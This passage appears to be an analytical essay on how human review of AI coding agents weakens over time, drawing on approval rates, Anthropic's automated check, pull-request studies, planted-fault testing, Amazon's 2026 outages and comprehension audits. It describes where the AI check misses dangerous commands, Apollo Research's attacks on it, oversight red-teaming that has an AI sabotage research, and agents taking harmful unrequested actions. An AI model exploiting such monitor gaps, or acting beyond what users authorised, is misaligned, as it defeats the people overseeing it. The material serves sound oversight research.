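Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping.

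Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption protects the user only if they notice the problem in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

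The comparison also doesn't show that individual users relaxed. Everyone in it had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. Some of the difference may reflect the time people take to change a default setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

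Some of the delegation looks justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Results were at least measured while oversight declined, although an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded.

In other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This is Hollnagel's trade-off, and it reduces review on the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

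### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures may not cover the same mix of users and commands.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If only one command in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent. Anthropic argues that many users approve commands by reflex, and bases this partly on a contrast with plans, in which the agent outlines what it intends to do and asks for approval. Users reject 39 per cent of plans.

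People evidently read the plans, but the two rates measure different things. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, while few people have a preference about a command that lists files. Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts for single commands show one line of raw code, the least informative format in use.

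*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The paper gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Because the sample includes only incidents, it can't be used to estimate how often either problem leads to harm.

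The 97 per cent also covers only the prompts that people still see. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any command, and that another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some time, 62 per cent of users had turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

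A developer who grants one of these permissions by clicking "don't ask again" on a busy day will not see the prompt on quieter days either. The developer has to restore the check deliberately, and nothing reminds them to do it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve agents' actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agents more. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents. These developers' odds of approving actions without close review were about 2.8 times those of the others, even after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers in safety-critical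 work also reported less careful approval than others for six of seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports, and people who approve carelessly may know of more problems because they have more of them.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

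The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that allows or blocks actions. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had worked alongside the check, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers would have caught 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, compared with about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well, so the testers were a weaker backup than their overall catch rate suggests.

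Attention also fell within a session. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed level. Every command still needed a click, so review coverage stayed complete while review depth fell by more than two-thirds. This decline is closer to the automation complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey describe than to an organisation's drift over months, because a new session may restore some of the lost attention. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

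The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may not have known what was normal in an unfamiliar environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to take more care than usual. Anthropic sells the product and was preparing to change its default, so it also had an interest in the result.

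The check did worse in Anthropic's own earlier test in March, when it let through 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that the company's agent had attempted during employees' work. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people had stopped the kind of action that the check sometimes allowed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that Anthropic's check stopped far fewer harmful actions on other sets of tasks.

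Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the check. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A model graded the sessions, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

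### From manual approval to an automated check

Until March 2026, users who found the approval prompts tiresome could turn them off or confine the agent to an isolated part of the computer, which takes effort to set up. Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, as an option on 24 March. It became available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, less than five months after its introduction, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Having a person approve each action, previously the default, became an option. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in current versions.

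The check reads the user's instructions and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action look reasonable. It does not run on simple file edits inside the project. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

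Anthropic announced the change, gave reasons and tested the replacement beforehand, so this was not drift in the sense of a reduction that nobody decided on. A check that stops most dangerous commands is a clear gain for a user who approved nearly everything, and a larger gain for one who had turned prompts off. The new mode also reverses some of the earlier loss, because while it is on, it ignores standing rules broad enough to let any code run.

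Users' habits and settings had already weakened the average user's review by the time Anthropic asked whether the check was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Alaska Airlines likewise compared each new maintenance interval with the current one. Such a comparison can support replacing a weakened review, but it does not show how much protection a careful review would give. The tester study had no group that saw fewer prompts or more informative ones.

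In March, Anthropic acknowledged that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Careful users can switch back to manual mode, but some will accept the default without asking whether the average user's results apply to them.

There was also pressure for speed. Anthropic reports that users of the check at companies that adopted it complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes, although more productive developers may have switched first. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, adopted it because tiresome prompts were leading engineers to bypass permissions altogether. Rasmussen's gradients help to explain why manual approval lost its value, and they also made a substitute attractive.

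An automated check can decay or improve in ways that a person's attention does not. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with invented examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. An improvement to the check reaches every user at once, as does a weakness, whereas nobody can retrain every user's attention. For individual commands, the check is best described as replacing human review that had already eroded. It will remain a good replacement only as long as somebody keeps measuring what it misses.

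### Who reviews an agent's finished code

Developers usually submit finished code as a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the project. GitHub, the site that hosts most of the projects in these studies, makes reviews and comments on public projects visible to everyone, so researchers can measure review without relying on the company that sells the agent.

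For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull requests of 2,860 projects in which both people and agents had proposed code. In mid-2025, over 50 per cent of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to between 12 and 14 per cent, close to the steady rate of about 14 per cent for code by people.

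The overall rate of unreviewed merges fell, whereas under simple drift it would have risen. The median project's rate was near zero in every month, so the change came from a minority of projects. In May 2025, 34 per cent of projects with agents' pull requests merged all of them unreviewed, and by February 2026 13 per cent did. Some projects may have become stricter, but stricter projects may also have started to use agents later, which would lower the overall rate even if no project changed its habits.

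Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review, along with 41 per cent of their changes that reorganised existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues infer from this that projects choose what to review by perceived risk, which is more like justified delegation than a general loss of care. But tests are themselves a layer of defence, and a faulty test can let later errors through.

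Reviews of agents' code were less independent. The table gives the average project's figures for the whole period. They show more unreviewed code than the early 2026 figures because they include the early months, when review was lax, and give small projects as much weight as large ones.

| People in the review discussion | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
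| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, a review by the developer who started it counts as independent, and 65.5 per cent of agents' pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48 per cent of people's. If the agent is only a tool, that developer is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4 per cent.

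For judging safety, the lower figure seems more accurate. The developer did not write the code and may spot errors in it, but a developer who gave the agent unclear or mistaken instructions will have trouble noticing the problems they caused. The developer also wants the work finished. Still, the check counts as some review, because a developer who reads an agent's code line by line scrutinizes it more than an author usually scrutinizes their own.

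Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. This share depends on what is counted as a review. If reviews by other AI agents are excluded, 84 per cent of the pull requests show no visible human involvement.

Yet in the projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, 29 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35 per cent of people's. Visible human involvement was almost identical, at 30.1 and 30.8 per cent. The 61 per cent therefore reflects which projects use agents more than how a given project treats their code. Duma and colleagues also had to count a pull request as unreviewed if nobody left a comment, although a maintainer may have read and accepted it without commenting.

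The content of people's reviews differed much more. About 26 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 per cent on people's pull requests. A reviewer can give such an instruction after a careful reading, but can also give one without having tried to understand the problem.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

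Project-wide figures can hide changes in individual reviewers. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change.

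The researchers also sorted all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience. From the least to the most experienced group, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, requests for changes halved from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before.

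Agents' pull requests did not get smaller as approval of them rose, so size is unlikely to explain the rise. Reviewers also did not become more lenient in general, since approval of people's code in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. This is some evidence against the explanation that reviewers were responding to better agents, because newcomers' approval should then have risen over time too.

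The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of the extra time was probably spent waiting in a queue rather than reading, which would fit a growing workload. But reviewers may have learned which of an agent's habits they could safely ignore. The rise is also modest compared with the Claude Code figures. Even the most experienced group approved well under half of what it reviewed, while users of approval prompts accept almost everything.

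However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for code by people. The reviewers may have been demanding, or the code may have needed more repair.

### Fewer comments on more code

The most recent repository study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), analysed 2,135 public AI research software projects from 224 organisations. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. It counted a merged pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

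The table below gives monthly totals for all accounts except 42, which were analysed separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, suggesting automation. It counts only comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines, and its last three rows cover only reviewed pull requests.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
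| Reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines changed per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Review coverage hardly changed for code without detected AI. It was lower for code with detected AI, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their early 2024 level for code without detected AI and to 36 per cent for code with it.

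Much of that fall comes from larger pull requests. Each reviewed pull request received about a quarter fewer comments than in 2024 but contained 1.6 to 2.1 times as many lines. Across all these projects, people wrote about twice as many comments a month as in early 2024, on nearly five times as much code. Some of this growth came from new or newly active projects. Reviewers were evidently not doing less work, but the amount of code had grown faster than their capacity to comment on it, as Naito's calculation would predict.

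The decline in comments per line may not mean that reviewers took less care. Bodkin and colleagues included generated files and copied libraries in their line counts, and nobody reads those closely. Automated tools may also have taken over the small corrections that people used to make. The decline was almost as steep where the researchers detected no AI, so agents cannot be the whole explanation unless much of the AI use went undetected. The detection methods miss some AI use, since a developer can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace.

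Human review fell more clearly for accounts that submit in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20 per cent in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the decline was much smaller, typically to about 40 per cent. These accounts' share of all merged pull requests also grew from 5 to 15 per cent. Together with the growth of AI-written code, this lowered the share of all merged code that another person had reviewed from 76 to 68 per cent, even though people reviewed a slightly larger share of ordinary code without detected AI. An organisation's operating point can therefore move because work shifts to a channel with less review, even if no reviewer becomes less careful.

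### Why the results conflict

Agarwal and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues found. The different dates of the studies explain part of the conflict. Yu's reviews run from January to July 2025, and most of the fall in unreviewed merges came later. Duma and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests as Yu, so their 61 per cent probably also describes the period when agents were new and Agarwal's figure was still over 50 per cent.

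| Study | Period | Who counts as a reviewer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | January to July 2025 | People with at least ten reviews of agents' code | Approvals up, comments down |
| Duma and colleagues | Probably mostly 2025 | People and AI agents | 61% of agents' pull requests without recorded review |
| Agarwal and colleagues | May 2025 to February 2026 | Anyone, including the person who started the agent | Unreviewed merges down to about the human rate |
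| Bodkin and colleagues | Early 2024, then October 2025 to June 2026 | People other than the author | Coverage mostly steady, comments per line down by more than half |

The studies also differ in that Agarwal's follows projects and Yu's follows reviewers. A project can become stricter while its reviewers become laxer, and one change may cause the other. Suppose a team has ten hours a week to review 100 pull requests from agents. If it reviews 50, each gets 12 minutes. If it then requires review of nearly everything and covers 88 in the same ten hours, each gets less than 7 minutes. Agarwal's method would show a large improvement, while Yu's would probably show fewer comments and quicker approval.

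Whether the stricter rule makes the code safer depends on how many faults the hurried reviewers miss. If a 12-minute review catches 80 per cent of the faults in a pull request, reviewing half of the pull requests catches 40 per cent of all faults. At 88 per cent coverage, a 7-minute review must catch more than about 45 per cent to improve on that. If it catches only 30 per cent, the code is less safe than before, although every public measure of coverage has improved.

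None of the four studies of pull requests counted the faults that got past review, so they don't show which side of that line real projects are on. Comments and approvals are only indirect signs of how closely reviewers examined the code. Researchers could measure this directly by planting faults, and would learn more by repeating the test as reviewers gained experience and the volume of code grew.

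## Ways to keep or restore a safety margin

Rasmussen saw three ways for an organisation to protect a safety margin. It can widen the margin, campaign for safer behaviour, or, as he preferred, show people where the safety boundary is and let them practise working near it.

He expected people to use up a wider margin, as drivers did with better brakes, and warned that they could end up less safe than before. Once they have moved back toward the boundary, their safety depends on how easily they can recover from a mistake, and some improvements make recovery harder. Suppose the refund shop adds a second AI to check the first, and its two employees respond by reading less. The shop does better in most weeks, but if both AIs make the same error, the employees take longer to notice it and are out of practice at deciding cases themselves.

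Commercial aviation has kept most of its added safety margin, so added margin is not always lost. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could maintain a margin, but only if they kept up constant pressure. In industries that were already fairly safe, he expected further gains to come from changing the conditions that shape behaviour in each kind of workplace.

He argues for a visible boundary partly on grounds of efficiency. Working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin, because people under pressure will erode that margin in unpredictable ways. But a visible limit helps only if it is in the right place. Alaska Airlines' mechanics knew how much end play the rules allowed and returned the aircraft to service because the jackscrew was within that limit.

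In human review of AI, the boundary is harder to see because it depends on how many errors the AI makes and how many the reviewers catch, and people can't learn either number from ordinary work.

### Planted test cases

Airports can measure how often their screeners detect threats, even though real bombs almost never appear. In *threat image projection*, software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' luggage. A message then tells the screener that the threat was fictional, whether or not they spotted it.

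The inserted images are also meant to keep screeners alert, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback. These experiments support the idea behind the inserted images, but they don't show how many real weapons screeners have stopped because of them.

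The refund shop could plant ten wrong drafts among its 1,000 each week, and stop any that the reviewers approve from reaching a customer. Reading the planted drafts would take 40 minutes a week. Reviewers who read carefully would catch nine of the ten on average, and those who skim would catch four. Careful readers would catch six or fewer in only about 1 per cent of weeks, while skimmers would do so in about 95 per cent, so one week's results would usually reveal the skimming. The results would also have corrected the team leader's belief that the AI had improved, because if it had, the reviewers would still have caught nine planted errors in ten.

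Slow drift is much harder to detect. The shop would need about 700 planted drafts before a fall from 90 to 85 per cent, and 700 after it, to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change. Each set would take more than a year of tests. A large organisation could pool results from many reviewers, but it might then miss a decline in one team.

The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. A manager will probably invent obvious mistakes, while the AI's own mistakes may be fluent and plausible. Past errors that customers or auditors discovered make better tests. If the organisation reuses tests, reviewers may learn to recognise them, and the catch rate will then rise while real errors get through as before. If the AI improves until it makes only five errors a week, two-thirds of the wrong drafts will be tests, and reviewers may assume that any error they find was planted.

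Organisations can also neglect the tests. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the agency responsible for airport security had not collected complete results from its inserted images, partly because some airports had not submitted theirs. The images also test only the person at the X-ray screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

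Anthropic used the same method once, in a study where testers saw one dangerous command among routine prompts. Repeating the test regularly would show whether attention was declining. Chan and colleagues propose a related method, *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated oversight, not the people involved.

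### A trial before the cut

A planted test can show that review has weakened, but an organisation considering a cut needs to know what the cut will do. Swedish researchers measured this for breast cancer screening in a randomised trial called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each woman's images for risk, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

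The trial recruited more than 105,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. To find out what the radiologists had missed, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Hernström and colleagues published the workload and detection figures in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer figures in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

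| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, and the rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower. The lower cancer rate could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and the result just met that standard.

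This is close to the opposite of drift, because the researchers chose the acceptable loss in advance, compared the new arrangement with full double reading rather than an already weakened version, and looked for the harm that a missed cancer would cause. The trial also kept a person reading every mammogram, whereas the refund shop switched to checking only flagged drafts. But the AI helped the radiologists as well as reducing their work, so the trial doesn't show that dropping the second reader without adding the AI would be safe.

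Even a good trial's results go out of date. The final results appeared three years after the last woman joined, and by then a clinic may have a newer version of the AI. Radiologists may also become less careful with low-risk images after years of finding almost nothing in them. The trial supports the arrangement it tested, but a hospital that adopts that arrangement would still have to count interval cancers and repeat part of the comparison after major changes.

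Few companies could run a trial this large, but many could use its design. The refund shop could send half its drafts, chosen at random, through the cheaper review for a month, then have someone carefully recheck a sample from each half. The shop could get an answer much sooner than the hospitals did, because the order record already shows whether a refund was correct.

### Tightening after incidents at Amazon

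Organisations often restore checks only after something goes wrong. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

The Financial Times reported that Amazon would tighten its checks on AI-assisted work. It quoted an internal briefing about a "trend of incidents" in which "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor (summarised in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

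Amazon denied this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the scale of the damage on its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

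The Financial Times saw two versions of the document for the meeting about the outages, and the later one omitted the reference to AI-assisted changes. Somebody may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

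According to NDTV, which cites internal documents seen by Business Insider, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If this applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI to write them, Amazon's denial that it had introduced a new rule for AI-assisted work could be true even though human review of that work had increased.

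Amazon's reset was a counter-gradient, meaning pressure away from the boundary of safe operation. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes it as a temporary measure to give the company time to strengthen longer-term safeguards. In the random-walk model, 13 weeks of reversed drift postponed the expected accident by only about 26 weeks. Whether the reset did more depends on the safeguards that followed it.

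Efficiency pressure at Amazon continued. Its chief executive had told staff that AI would let the company manage with fewer people. The company had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, and second reviewers have to come from the employees who remain.

In June 2026, about when the 90 days would have ended, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine argued that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). He had been using Vaughan's idea of normalization of deviance since 2017. He predicted that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

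Brandwine's alternative is to hold a person responsible for everything their agents do. Each agent has its own identity in the logs, narrow permissions and automated limits on its actions. But holding someone responsible after the event doesn't stop a bad change, and a busy engineer can be accountable for code they haven't read. Hembree notes that Amazon also sells services for running agents, and that customers can run more of them if nobody has to approve each step. Brandwine's remarks concern approvals of agents' actions, not reviews of finished code, so they don't show that Amazon abandoned the March measures.

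Amazon later changed one of the pressures on its engineers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that the company's new guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. Engineers who no longer have to show heavy AI use have one less reason to accept code without reading it. The change could outlast a 90-day rule because nobody has to keep enforcing it against engineers' own interests. But the pressure for speed remains. The same article describes an Amazon team that took an AI model from concept to public release in under a week.

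### Checks on understanding

A second approval helps little if neither reviewer understands the change. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues, whose repository data showed fewer comments per line of code, proposed *comprehension audits* to test understanding directly. They designed the audits for frontier AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice. In the meeting, which lasts up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. At least one of them must give an adequate answer about each important aspect of the work. They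 don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team shows it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to bluff.

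The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *f* is 25 per cent, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding one. At 10 per cent, 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance, and at 5 per cent the same 22 give only 68 per cent. Fairly few audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they will probably miss a problem confined to one small team unless auditors already suspect it.

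Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours of the company's time. Each audit would therefore take the auditors roughly 45 hours and the company 7. Those hours are trivial for a large AI company, but the pauses after failed audits could be much more expensive. At a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 audits a quarter would produce about four failures, each of which could delay a release.

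Nobody has yet tried the audits. The best evidence that they might change behaviour is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. In it, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. A pilot in which everyone passed would be hard to interpret, since the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy. Someone who can explain a design may still overlook a fault in the code.

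Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to weaken the audits over time and suggest outside auditors, public reports and eventually legal requirements as protection. Their design is also vulnerable because auditors would periodically revise the pass mark with delegates from the research teams they audit. Each revision could be sensible, but if failures keep delaying releases, those delegates will have a reason to ask for a lower standard. Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary creeps in this way. Regrading the same few old cases each year would show whether the standard had moved.

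### Continuous indicators

Drift continues between audits and trials. The program Krasnovsky used to measure software retries runs continuously, so an engineer could pause a series of changes before the system reached a limit.

One obstacle to monitoring a safety margin is that the software keeps changing. Engineers split, merge and replace components, and after a split, a counter that used to cover one activity may cover only half of it. In eight test runs with such changes, Krasnovsky compared a monitoring program that kept its original definitions with one that was updated from engineers' notes. Each had 362 chances to judge whether part of the system was within its limit. The outdated program could judge only 129 and got 48 of those wrong. The updated program judged 304, all correctly, and withheld judgement on the other 58 because it lacked comparable data.

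The same can happen to measures of human review. Suppose the refund shop tracks corrections per 100 drafts, and its supplier then changes the AI so that it handles simple and disputed claims separately. The old figure now mixes two kinds of work in new proportions, and it may fall even if staff read the drafts as carefully as before. Reporting no judgement is better than reporting a reassuring number, but only if managers don't assume that no judgement means review is going well.

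Krasnovsky also compared two ways of measuring change. In 250 pairs of runs, the program monitored how 11 components shared a computer's processing time. It detected a gradual shift earlier in 207 pairs when it compared the shares as ratios instead of subtracting percentages, and the average gain was about 50 seconds. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent is easy to miss as a change of one percentage point, but as a ratio it is a doubling. The ratio method raised slightly more false alarms, 9 against 6, but kept most of its advantage when Krasnovsky made it stricter.

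An earlier warning is useful only if someone acts on it and the action helps. Krasnovsky has not tested whether this happens, and cites a trial of another system in which intervention came earlier but the reduction in time spent outside limits was inconclusive.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest indicators of human review that a company could extract from its records of work with AI agents. These include how long people inspect an agent's output, how often they question it and how much they revise its documentation. Bodkin and colleagues treat these as clues for auditors, not proof, because the figures can stay stable even when understanding is poor. If managers turned inspection time into a target, staff could meet it by leaving the output open without reading it.

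### Checks that add no safety

All these measures take time, and organisations tend to accumulate them. Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues named the problem in their 2018 paper *Safety clutter*, which describes procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work itself safer. Clutter builds up when two checks do the same job, when an organisation applies a precaution to work that doesn't need it, or when it specifies a task in needless detail. Adding a check after an incident is easier than removing one, because somebody has to take responsibility for what might happen after the removal.

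Their argument implies that dropping a check does not always reduce the safety margin, so restoring it is not always the remedy for drift. In Hollnagel's terms, a useless check takes time from a useful one. People also learn from useless checks that some safety rules are only paperwork. An approval prompt for a command that lists files takes a click and prevents no harm, and after a few hundred of these the user may click just as quickly to approve a command that deletes files. Removing the prompts for harmless commands could therefore make the remaining ones more effective.

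Useless checks are hard to tell from valuable backups because both can go years without catching a problem. Managers under pressure to save money also have an incentive to see safeguards as clutter.

Planted faults can show whether a check is redundant or a working defence. A company that requires two reviewers for every code change, as Amazon reportedly did during its reset, could use them to test whether the second reviewer adds anything. It could insert 60 realistic faults after the first review, choosing types that first reviewers have missed before. If the second reviewer caught none of them, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the second review stops fewer than 5 per cent of such faults. It could then drop that review and give the first reviewer more time. If the second reviewer caught 30, the company would know that the second review was a working defence.
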